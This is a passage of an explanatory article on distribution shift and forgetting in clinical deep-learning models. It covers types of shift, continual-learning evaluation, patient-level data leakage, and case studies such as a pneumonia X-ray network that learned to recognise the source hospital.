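# Why clinical deep-learning models lose accuracy on new patient data, and what continual learning can do about it

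## Patient data, distribution shift and continual learning

A clinical deep-learning model is a neural network that takes data about a patient, such as a chest X-ray, an electrocardiogram (ECG) or a hospital record, and returns a diagnosis, a risk or the outline of a tumour. Developers train the network on past patients whose diagnoses they know, and clinicians use it on new ones. The network is often less accurate on the new patients, because populations, scanners and medical practice differ between hospitals and change over the years. Developers can retrain it on newer data, but a retrained network often does worse on the patients it used to handle well. Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to keep training a network on new data without this loss.

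### Training and testing on past patients

A network computes a function f that depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Write x for what the network receives about a patient (an image, say) and y for the correct answer (the biopsy result). A loss function L measures how far the output f(x) lies from y; the squared difference is a simple choice. Training changes the weights in many small steps so as to lower the average loss over n past patients:

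average loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + L(y₂, f(x₂)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))]

A hospital cares about a model's expected loss on future patients. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021) point out in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* that nobody can compute this loss, because doing so would require data on every possible patient. The average loss on past patients serves as an estimate.

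On the training patients, this average underestimates the loss on new patients, because a network with very many weights can fit chance features of its examples along with the disease. Developers therefore keep some patients out of training, as a held-out test set, and measure the loss on them. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains why this works. If test patients and future patients all come independently from one fixed distribution, and the developers chose their network without using the test patients, then any future patient could just as well have landed in the test set. The average loss on the test set is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on future patients. The assumption that all examples come independently from the same, unchanging distribution is called the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption.

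Medical data can violate both parts of the assumption that samples are independent and identically distributed. Independence fails when one person contributes many records. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of 600 short segments of brain recording from 30 people. For a claim about new people, the sample size is 30. A random split of the segments puts parts of the same person's recording in both the training and test sets, so the network can use personal traits it learned in training, and the test score comes out too high. Repeating the random split a hundred times gives a steadier score, but it still doesn't measure accuracy on new people. Splitting by patient does, and a claim about new hospitals requires splitting by hospital.

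The "identically distributed" part is harder, because a random split only compares patients from the same source. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The people scanned had to be smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia. A winning model could score well on held-out scans from this group and still mistake another disease for cancer in an ordinary clinic. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that in a 2019 skin-lesion challenge, the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnoses) was 82.0% on a familiar benchmark but 58.8% on images chosen to reflect clinical variety. Part of that drop came from diagnoses that were absent from the training data.

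External validation, which means testing on patients from an institution that supplied no training data, is a stronger check than a random split. However, Dockès and colleagues note that if severely ill patients are hard to recruit everywhere, two separately collected datasets will both lack them, so testing on the second will not reveal this gap in the first.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

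Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. To describe what has changed, let P(x, y) be the probability of a patient with input x and diagnosis y. It factors in two ways, with the bar read as "given":

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

The first form multiplies how common an input is by how likely the diagnosis is for that input. The second multiplies how common the diagnosis is by how often patients with that diagnosis produce that input.

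**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. It occurs, for example, when a hospital's patients are older than those in the training data but a given scan still implies the same diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) names differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations as the usual causes in imaging.

A model can lose accuracy on new patients even when the relation between input and diagnosis stays the same, because it has only estimated that relation from the examples it had. Dockès and colleagues show that a flexible model can still work well on an older population if the training data cover it, whereas a model too simple for the true relation may fit only the range where most of its training patients fell. No model is guaranteed to be accurate on kinds of input absent from its training data. A new scanner also changes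 how the same anatomy appears in the image, so a given pattern of pixels may no longer mean the same thing. For this reason, Castro, Walker and Glocker's *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) treats "acquisition shift" separately from a change in the population.

**Prevalence shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same, meaning that the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. Researchers often cause it by training on equal numbers of ill and healthy people. For example, a model might flag 90% of ill people and, wrongly, 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people of whom 500 are ill, it flags 450 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 90% of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 50 of 1,000 people are ill, it flags 45 correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 32% of its alarms are right. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the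 share of ill people found, drops from 0.90 to 0.47, although the model's output for any given image is unchanged. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that F1 and accuracy, which both depend on prevalence, are among the most widely used measures in medical imaging studies.

If the new prevalence is known, Bayes' rule can be used to correct the model's probabilities without retraining. The probability of each diagnosis is multiplied by the ratio of that diagnosis's new frequency to its old one, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. In the example, this changes the probability of disease after an alarm from 90% to the correct 32%.

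**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a diagnosis or outcome given an input, for some reason other than a change in prevalence. Castro and colleagues describe an international project in which health centres use slightly different grading scales, so the same image receives different labels at different centres. Reweighting the old examples cannot fix this. Someone has to reconcile the labels or annotate some of the images again.

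The qualification about prevalence matters because, as the screening example shows, P(y|x) also changes when P(y) does. Papers define prevalence shift differently. The standard definition, used by Dockès and colleagues and by Castro and colleagues, holds P(x|y) fixed. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) instead holds P(y|x) fixed, which would make prevalence shift a special case of covariate shift.

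Roschewitz and colleagues' account of why the type of shift matters in practice is better supported. Recalibrating a model's outputs can fix a prevalence shift, but it may make performance much worse if the real cause is a new scanner. Harmonising the images helps with a scanner change but not with a prevalence shift. Telling the two apart takes care. In their tests on batches of 250 mammography exams, a detector that used only the model's outputs caught 25% of scanner changes. Detectors that compared image features caught at least 80%, unless the network that extracted the features had random weights.

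Real shifts seldom fit just one of the three definitions, which are best read as components that can occur together. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues that a change in the patient population will often come with a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, for instance when an unmeasured factor affects both the inputs and the outcome.

### Two different failures

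Suppose a network trained at hospital A scores 0.90 there on some measure of accuracy but only 0.78 at hospital B. The network's weights are the same at both hospitals, so the drop comes from differences between their patients. Hospital B then retrains the network on its own patients, which raises the score there to 0.88 but lowers the score at hospital A to 0.80. This second drop comes from the change in weights, since hospital A's patients are the same as before.

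The drop at B is a failure of a fixed model under distribution shift, while the drop at A is forgetting, a loss of accuracy on earlier data caused by training on later data. Papers on the subject often don't separate the two. *Continual Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Kumari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023), for example, begins with models that perform worse on data slightly unlike their training data, then presents continual learning as the alternative to retraining on everything. Continual learning acts on how a network changes during training, so it directly addresses forgetting. It can help with the drop at B only once usable data from B have arrived, so the first patients there get the model from hospital A, whatever method its developers plan to use later. For most methods, usable data must include diagnoses, and Castro and colleagues observe that data from clinical use usually don't.

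van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, define continual learning as incremental learning from a stream of data whose distribution changes. The word "incremental" carries the demand that new learning add to the old and not overwrite it. Fine-tuning, which continues to train an existing model on new data with no measure against forgetting, tends to fail that demand badly. A lack of room in the network is not to blame, since the same network can learn both sets of data if the training mixes them.

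The obvious remedy is therefore joint training, which uses the data from all hospitals and periods at once, and companies commonly retrain from scratch on all the data they hold. In medicine, access to data is often as much of an obstacle as the computation required. Privacy rules may let a developer use a hospital's data only for a short time, or may forbid moving the data outside the hospital. Continual-learning methods aim to approach the performance of joint training without having all the data together. Most studies use joint training as the upper point of comparison and fine-tuning as the lower.

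### Tasks, and whether the model is told the task

In continual learning experiments, researchers divide the stream of data into blocks called tasks. The network trains on one task at a time, and in the basic setting it cannot access data from earlier tasks. The job may be the same in each task. For example, finding pneumonia at hospital A and finding pneumonia at hospital B count as two tasks.

Medical studies use four main kinds of sequence, all of which appear together in a study of ECG diagnosis by Kiyasseh, Zhu and Clifton (2021), *A clinical deep learning framework for continually learning from cardiac signals*. The next task may bring:

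- new diseases, so that the list of possible answers grows;
- a new period, such as another season or another year;
- a new sensor, such as a different ECG lead or scanner;
- a new institution, which can change patients, equipment, prevalence and labelling all at once.

A new sensor mainly changes the inputs. A new disease falls outside the three kinds of shift as usually defined, because the old model has no output for it. Among the medical imaging studies that Kumari and colleagues surveyed, 44.4% used sequences in which the source or character of the data changed, and 32.1% used sequences of new classes. A few used batches from a single unchanged source, which test a network's ability to learn in stages but involve no shift. Experiments use sharp boundaries between tasks mostly for convenience. A hospital may replace a scanner overnight, but its population changes gradually, so a method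 that relies on a signal marking where one task ends and the next begins may not get one.

Results also depend heavily on whether the model receives a task label, such as "hospital A", along with the patient's data when it makes a prediction. With that label, developers can give each hospital its own task-specific parameters, which are weights the network uses only for that hospital. They can even keep a separate network for each task, which, as van de Ven and colleagues remark, avoids forgetting entirely. The difficulty is then to do better than separate networks by using what the tasks have in common.

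*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) sorts continual-learning experiments into three types by how they treat task identity. In task-incremental learning, the model is told which task it is performing. In domain-incremental learning, it is not told, but it does not need to infer the task because the question is the same in every one. In class-incremental learning, the model must infer the task as part of its answer.

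When the tasks are different hospitals, supplying the task label is realistic because each installation's location is known. When the tasks are different diseases, the label can give away part of the diagnosis. Suppose a network has learned diseases 1 and 2 in one task and 3 and 4 in the next. If it is given the label for the second task, it only has to choose between 3 and 4. A doctor with an undiagnosed patient cannot supply that label, so the network must choose among all four. Kumari and colleagues found that medical papers use these terms loosely, and that the same split of a dataset can count as task-incremental or class-incremental depending on which classes the final test includes. A high score on a sequence of diseases therefore means little unless the reader knows which setting was tested.

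### Measuring accuracy and forgetting

The usual measure of a diagnostic model is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how ill people rank against healthy ones, so a pure prevalence shift leaves it unchanged, and it can stay high even when the model's predicted probabilities are badly wrong.

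Studies of segmentation, the outlining of an organ or tumour, commonly report the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's and the expert's outlines, divided by the sum of the two outlined areas. If the model marks 100 pixels and the expert marks 80, with 60 in common, the score is 120/180, or 0.67. The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for full agreement.

To measure forgetting, researchers keep a test set for every task and run all of them again after each round of training. Backward transfer (BWT) is the average change in performance on earlier tasks between learning them and the end of the sequence. For T tasks,

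BWT = [(change on task 1) + … + (change on task T−1)] / (T−1)

The last task is left out because nothing came after it. Here is an invented sequence of three hospitals, with AUROC as the measure:

| Hospital, in order of training | When learned | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.86 | not counted |

BWT is (−0.15 − 0.04)/2 = −0.095, which is negative and so indicates forgetting. A positive value would mean that later training had improved the model on earlier hospitals. The final average is (0.75 + 0.84 + 0.86)/3 = 0.817.

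Each figure can mislead on its own. A network that scored 0.60 at every hospital when it first learned them and 0.60 at the end would have a BWT of zero, which indicates no forgetting, but it would perform too poorly to be useful. This problem can arise in practice because methods that reduce forgetting often make the model worse at learning new data. The average doesn't show that performance has fallen far more at hospital A than at hospital B. Both figures cover only hospitals that contributed training data, so external validation is needed to measure how the model would perform at a fourth hospital.

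## How changes in patients, equipment and practice lower accuracy

When a network that hasn't been retrained loses accuracy, either the patients or their data have changed, or the original test overestimated its accuracy. Both happen, and the drop alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

### Patient mix and prevalence

A model's overall accuracy can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if its accuracy on each kind of patient stays the same. Suppose it gives the right diagnosis for 95% of people under 65 and 80% of older people. At a hospital where 70% of patients are under 65, its accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80% = 90.5%. Where only 30% are under 65, it is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 80% = 84.5%. A developer who reports accuracy by age group can calculate the second figure in advance if the accuracy within each group is the same at the new hospital.

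Patients "over 65" include both fit people of 66 and frail people of 90. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that detects fractures of the neck vertebrae on CT scans. In a new group of older trauma patients, it found 86% of fractures, compared with 85% in its original test. Its specificity, the share of people without a fracture whom it correctly identifies, fell from 94% to 70%. The reviewers suggest age-related changes in anatomy or differences in scan quality as possible reasons. The study compared 50 people with fractures and 50 without, so each additional false alarm lowers specificity by two percentage points, and the true size of the drop is uncertain.

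A change in prevalence doesn't affect sensitivity (the share of ill people the model flags) or specificity, but it changes the share of alarms that are correct, especially when the condition is rare. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, as in the earlier screening example, 79% of alarms are correct when 30% of people are ill. When only 1% are ill, the model flags 9 people correctly and 99 wrongly out of 1,000, so only 8% of alarms are correct, although its AUROC is unchanged. Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* that test sets enriched with diseased cases can measure how well a model separates ill people from healthy ones, but that the predictive values they yield may not apply to routine practice.

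In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, using records from Ilsan Hospital in South Korea. They then tested the networks on intensive-care patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital. One network had an AUROC of 0.950 at Ilsan and 0.956 in MIMIC-IV, but the share of its alarms that were right fell from 48% to 29%. Lower prevalence accounts for essentially the whole fall. Kidney injury occurred in 11.4% of Ilsan admissions and 4.9% of MIMIC-IV admissions, and with sensitivity and specificity fixed at their Ilsan values, that difference alone would have lowered the share to 27%.

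### Equipment, laboratories and missing inputs

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, and training fits its weights to the numbers that particular machines produce. Another scanner may render the same tissue brighter, sharper or noisier. This shifts the features that the early layers compute and the later layers build on, so the final score can cross the threshold for an alarm although the tissue is no different. In pathology, variation starts before the slide is scanned. Yousef and colleagues list differences in how laboratories preserve, cut, stain and scan tissue. Software that adjusts the colours of slides can remove some of this variation, but it can't add kinds of disease that the training data lacked or reconcile labels that two laboratories assign differently. A network can even learn to recognise the hospital from such differences between images, as happened with pooled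 chest X-rays.

Training on more varied images can reduce the loss of accuracy. In one study in Suleman and colleagues' review, a network that detects multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans reached an AUROC of 0.836 on external data. Adding synthetic lesions, made by a second network, to the training images raised the AUROC to 0.933. This suggests that much of the original shortfall came from a lack of variety in the training images.

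Late or missing values can affect a model that reads hospital records much as a new scanner affects one that reads images. If a blood result is still pending, the software must use an old value or fill in a typical one, and the model then scores the patient from slightly inaccurate data. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. In the two systems used in acute care, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that depended on staff completing some step of their work. These gaps tend to occur when a ward is busy or a patient has just arrived, so they can affect some patients far more than others.

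### Treatment and coding

A change in practice can cause concept shift, in which the correct output for the same input changes. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* gives the examples of a hospital revising its diagnostic protocols and radiologists changing their view of which visible signs indicate disease. The network still returns the same answer for the same image, but clinicians now consider a different answer correct.

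Changes in treatment also make models that predict outcomes less accurate. If a certain pattern of blood results used to precede death in 30% of patients and a new drug cuts that to 15%, a model trained on the earlier patients will overstate the risk. The model may also cause such a change itself. If its alarm leads clinicians to treat a patient early and the patient does not deteriorate, the record shows a false alarm. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in which this effect reduced the model's predictive validity over time. A fall in measured accuracy may therefore partly reflect successful treatment, and retraining the model on those records without accounting for the treatment could teach it that the warning signs are harmless.

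Hospitals can change how they keep records without changing how they care for patients. In 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which raised the number of codes from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, 2025) examined 239,246 admissions in MIMIC-IV from 2008 to 2019. The study grouped the codes of both editions into common chapters, trained models on each year to predict death in hospital, and tested every model on every year. The models generally performed best when the training and test years used the same edition.

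The overall death rate stayed stable, so prevalence shift was not the cause. But how often each chapter appeared changed, and so did how strongly some chapters were associated with death. A chapter can become associated with a higher risk simply because the new edition puts milder cases in other chapters. The models in this study were ensembles of decision trees, but a neural network given the same codes would face the same change. Anonymisation blurs the dates in MIMIC-IV by up to a year, which could make the break between the two periods look sharper than it was. However, the main conclusions held when Fernández-Narro repeated the analysis with the database's original three-year groups.

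### Repeated recordings from one patient

Some of the accuracy that disappears on new patients was never there, because the original test broke the independence half of the i.i.d. assumption. Recordings from one person resemble each other, so each further recording adds less information than a recording from someone new. The intraclass correlation ρ measures the resemblance. It is the share of the total variance in a measurement that comes from stable differences between people. With m recordings per person, the variance of an average exceeds what independent recordings would give by a factor known as the design effect:

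design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

*Sample size calculations based on a difference in medians* works through a case with m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, where the design effect is 2.8. A hundred recordings from ten people are then worth about 36 independent ones. However many recordings one person provides, together they are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ones, here five. If ρ is 1, as for a diagnosis that is the same in every recording, each person counts once. In a dental study, *Are arch width measurements from Invisalign arch width tables reliable?*, 840 measurements from 35 patients were worth only about 72 to 88 independent ones.

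A small effective sample gives the network fewer differences between people to learn from. The larger danger is the split by recording described earlier, which lets a network score well by recognising individual people. Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured this effect in electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They trained a published network design on two-second segments of recordings from 49 people with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 with memory complaints but no measurable impairment. When they split the segments at random, the network classified 99.8% of the test segments correctly. When they kept all of each person's segments on the same side of the split, its accuracy was 53.0%, with a confidence interval that included the 50% expected from guessing.

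The network had apparently learned which people were ill but little about the illness. A hospital that adopted it on the strength of the first figure would see accuracy fall sharply, even if its patients came from the same population. The result doesn't show that EEGs contain no sign of Alzheimer's disease, since Brookshire and colleagues deliberately reused the design without tuning it. In a second experiment, which tested seizure detection in 14 patients, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.1%. The gap was smaller because each patient had segments with and without a seizure, so recognising the patient didn't reveal whether a segment contained one. Of 63 published studies that they checked, only 17 clearly avoided the error.

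EEGs are prone to this because they differ so much from person to person. In *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026) analysed data from 15 people who had four sessions over 199 days, and found that a person's identity explained far more of the variation in common EEG features than the session did. Heart recordings are also affected. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, the correlation between estimated and true blood pressure was about 0.6 when one person's records could appear in both the training and test data, and 0.29 to 0.37 when they could not. *Artificial Intelligence for Myocardial Infarction Detection via Electrocardiogram*, a review of models that detect heart attacks, reports that several models with at least 99% accuracy on random or same-patient splits lost 4 to 8 points on unseen patients or outside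 data. In some harder settings, accuracy fell from about 99% to about 55%.

### Losses at new hospitals

The broadest measurement of this loss in accuracy comes from intensive care. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration from routine records. Only 84 included external validation, and 82 of those reported an AUROC. On external data, the AUROC fell by 0.037 on average (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052), which means the models ranked about four fewer pairs of patients correctly in every hundred.

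Individual results ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. Nearly half of the models (49.5%) lost more than 0.05, which suggests that the typical loss was somewhat larger than the average; the statistical method gave extreme results little weight. Another 5.5% gained more than 0.05, which Rockenschaub and colleagues attribute to differences between the patient populations. Two American databases, MIMIC and eICU, appeared in 83% of the validated studies, so the average is weak evidence of how accuracy changes when a model moves from, for example, an American hospital to an Indian one.

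The kidney-injury study shows how much the loss can vary within one project. Lee and colleagues also tested their models at a second Korean hospital, Chuncheon Sacred Heart. The table gives the AUROC for predictions made at the onset of injury (0 hours) and three days earlier (72 hours). The first three models are neural networks, and XGBoost is based on decision trees.

| Model | Hours before onset | Ilsan (development) | Chuncheon | MIMIC-IV |
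|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-Attention | 0 | 0.950 | 0.864 | 0.956 |
| Masked CNN | 0 | 0.961 | 0.818 | 0.963 |
| ITE-Transformer | 0 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.962 |
| XGBoost | 0 | 0.899 | 0.824 | 0.686 |
| LSTM-Attention | 72 | 0.928 | 0.631 | 0.599 |
| Masked CNN | 72 | 0.944 | 0.759 | 0.648 |
| ITE-Transformer | 72 | 0.901 | 0.776 | 0.713 |
| XGBoost | 72 | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.673 |

For predictions at onset, all three networks did at least as well in Boston as at Ilsan, but worse at Chuncheon, the other Korean hospital. For predictions three days ahead, every model lost accuracy at both Boston and Chuncheon, and the networks lost more than XGBoost at Chuncheon. The Ilsan scores were little help in predicting these losses. The network with the best AUROC at Ilsan was the weakest of the three at Chuncheon for predictions at onset.

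The high MIMIC-IV figures warrant some caution. The study included patients with kidney injury only if they had at least 72 hours of data before onset, but the median stay in the MIMIC-IV group was 1.6 days. Record length may therefore have helped to separate patients with kidney injury from those without it. The MIMIC-IV group also included only 273 patients with kidney injury.

In radiology, Suleman and colleagues reviewed studies from 2022 to 2025 and found a median AUROC drop of about 0.03 on external data. Only six studies met their criteria, and only four of those reported AUROC on both internal and external data. They also cite an earlier review of 86 deep-learning algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10. Some of the six models in the newer review lost little accuracy. The AUROC of a network that distinguishes COVID-19 from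 influenza on chest CT fell from 0.91 to 0.90, while its specificity rose. The accuracy of a bone metastasis classifier trained on data from several hospitals fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Suleman and colleagues link smaller losses to training at several centres. This is plausible, but each of the six studies covered a different task, so differences in task difficulty could also explain the smaller losses.

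A deep network can lose more accuracy on new data than a simpler model and still be more accurate. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) compared BEHRT, a network that reads a patient's medical history in order, with established risk scores on English health records. When the models were trained on some regions and tested on others, BEHRT's AUROC for predicting heart failure within five years fell from 0.954 to 0.909. The AUROC of QRISK3, a standard statistical score, fell less, from 0.895 to 0.883, but stayed lower than BEHRT's. Li and colleagues suggest that deep networks learn the associations in their training population very thoroughly, including those that don't hold elsewhere.

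### Losses over time

In the same study, Li and colleagues also trained models on patients whose follow-up began by 2000 and tested them on patients from each of the next ten years. Every model's AUROC fell as the time between the training and test periods increased. The researchers suspected concept shift because most inputs, apart from blood pressure and smoking status, had hardly changed in distribution. But they compared the inputs one at a time, so they would have missed a change in how inputs combine.

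When the models were retrained with newer data, their AUROC stayed within 2% from year to year, but their predicted probabilities improved little, especially for heart failure, whose incidence had changed most. One likely reason is that a five-year outcome takes five years to observe, so even the newest model had learned from patients who entered the study at least five years before those it was tested on.

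Kopanitsa's four deployed systems show changes in accuracy more clearly, because nobody altered the models or their thresholds during the study. The table gives each system's AUROC and calibration slope in validation before deployment, in the first six months of use, and afterwards. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk go on to have the event. The slope describes how actual risk rises with predicted risk on a log-odds scale. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, 83% of patients given a 90% risk would have the event, as would 17% of those given a 10% risk.

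| System | AUROC: before, early, later | Calibration slope: before, early, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, calibration had clearly worsened within six months while the AUROC had barely moved, but in system D the AUROC fell early and by more than in any other system. The decline in calibration was much more strongly associated with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics, with standardised regression coefficients of −0.21 to −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.03 to −0.06 for demographics. This association comes from four systems at one organisation and may not be causal, since a new records system, for example,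 could cause missing data and change care at the same time. Missing inputs are still a useful warning sign because staff can count them at once, whereas confirmed diagnoses for system C took two to eight weeks to arrive.

Writers on this subject often cite a much starker figure, that 91% of models degrade over time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets and observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. Fifteen of the datasets concern flight delays at American airports, eleven concern closing share prices, two concern the weather in Basel, and four concern waiting times for examinations at a hospital's outpatient facilities. None involves a diagnosis or a patient's health.

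Vela and colleagues also don't say how much error had to rise for a pair to count as degraded, so the 91% may include mild cases. Some models stayed accurate for years, including one that predicted patient waiting times, even though its data had drifted noticeably. On one weather dataset, a linear model stayed stable while a neural network failed after a year of good predictions. The paper is good evidence that ageing depends on the model as well as the data, but the 91% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for clinical AI.

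### What the AUROC leaves out

Most of the losses above are changes in AUROC, but clinicians act on alarms, which depend on a threshold. Lee and colleagues chose their thresholds at Ilsan and kept them at the other sites. For predictions three days ahead, the ITE-Transformer's specificity was 84% at Ilsan but 7% in MIMIC-IV, where it raised an alarm for 93% of the patients who did not develop kidney injury. Only 5.1% of its alarms there were correct, hardly more than the 4.9% of patients who had the condition. The model was practically useless at that threshold, although its AUROC was a mediocre 0.713. A new threshold chosen on local patients would recover some of its value.

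The AUROC can also hide poor performance within groups. For example, a model might use only age, giving every older patient the same high score and every younger patient the same low one. At a hospital with 1,000 older patients, of whom 300 are ill, and 1,000 younger patients, of whom 50 are ill, its AUROC is 0.72. Within either age group it is 0.5, no better than chance. If the model moves to a hospital that treats only older people, its AUROC drops to 0.5, and a move in the opposite direction would raise it to 0.72, even if the disease, the equipment and the model stay the same.

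Finding such failures requires testing the model on local patients and measuring results for each group. Bielick and colleagues report that of 2,425 American hospitals that use predictive models, 61% evaluate accuracy on their own patients and 44% check for bias. They also note that a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic had an AUROC of 0.63 in external validation, far below the advertised figure.

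## How pooled data teach a model to recognise the hospital

A common response to accuracy losses at new hospitals is to train on data from several hospitals. The extra variety can help, but if one hospital has a much higher rate of disease than another, the source of an image in the merged data becomes evidence about the diagnosis. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can use this evidence, and its score on merged test data will then overstate how well it detects the disease.

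### Where the correlation comes from

The best-known example is a set of chest X-rays that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, merged from two American hospitals. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and in 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Bayes' rule gives the value of knowing the hospital:

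odds of disease = odds of disease at that hospital × likelihood ratio of the image

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common such an image is among patients with pneumonia than among patients without it. Suppose it depends only on how the lungs look and is the same at both hospitals. Before the image is considered, the odds of pneumonia are 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH. For identical lungs, the odds after considering the image are therefore also about 43 times higher if it came from Mount Sinai.

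Training lowers the average loss over the merged images, and including this factor of 43 lowers it further, so a network that can identify the hospital will tend to learn the factor. If all future patients came from these two hospitals in the same proportions, as the i.i.d. assumption requires, the factor would make the predicted probabilities more accurate. The factor has no basis at a third hospital, where the network may raise or lower its estimate of a patient's risk because the scanner resembles one of the first two. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no medical connection to it.

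When each diagnosis comes from a different source, the source predicts the diagnosis perfectly. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) trained a network on COVID-19 X-rays from a German hospital and X-rays of other pneumonia from the NIH. Its AUROC was 1.00 on held-out images from these sources and 0.38, worse than guessing, on images from elsewhere. Cropping the images to the lungs evidently hadn't removed the signs of their origin. When both kinds of X-ray came from the same regional health system in Spain, the AUROC was 0.96 on sources used in training and 0.63 on new ones.

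### The pneumonia study of 2018

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a standard image network on the NIH data alone, the Mount Sinai data alone and both together. They used the Indiana X-rays, 1.0% of which showed pneumonia, only as an external test of pneumonia detection. The table gives the AUROC on patients held out of training.

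| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai merged | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the merged test data but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also scored far lower when the same merged images were split by hospital, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

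The AUROC compares every positive case with every negative one, so merging two test sets adds pairs of patients from different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positive images (91.5%), and the NIH supplied 110,767 of the 138,648 negative ones (79.9%). About 73% of all positive-negative pairs (91.5% × 79.9%) therefore match a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets all of these pairs right, even though it ignores the lungs.

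| Positive from | Negative from | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | All |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Half (ties) |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Half (ties) |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | None |

This rule has an AUROC of 0.731 + ½ × (0.184 + 0.068) = 0.857. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule on the actual test set, which held about a fifth of the patients, and obtained 0.861.

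The same table accounts for the network's AUROC of 0.931. If the network ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked images from the same hospital as well as it did in the separate tests, its AUROC would be 0.731 + 0.184 × 0.805 + 0.068 × 0.733 = 0.929. Separating the hospitals is therefore enough to explain the high AUROC, without any improvement in detecting pneumonia. Multiplying the odds for every patient at one hospital by the same factor doesn't change how those patients rank against each other, which is why the AUROC within each hospital stayed close to that of the network trained there alone.

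Some of this separation may have causes other than pooling. The network trained only at Mount Sinai could not have learned that the two hospitals' disease rates differ, yet it scored 0.862 on the merged data. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, so they may have shown more disease, or signs of portable equipment that were associated with disease.

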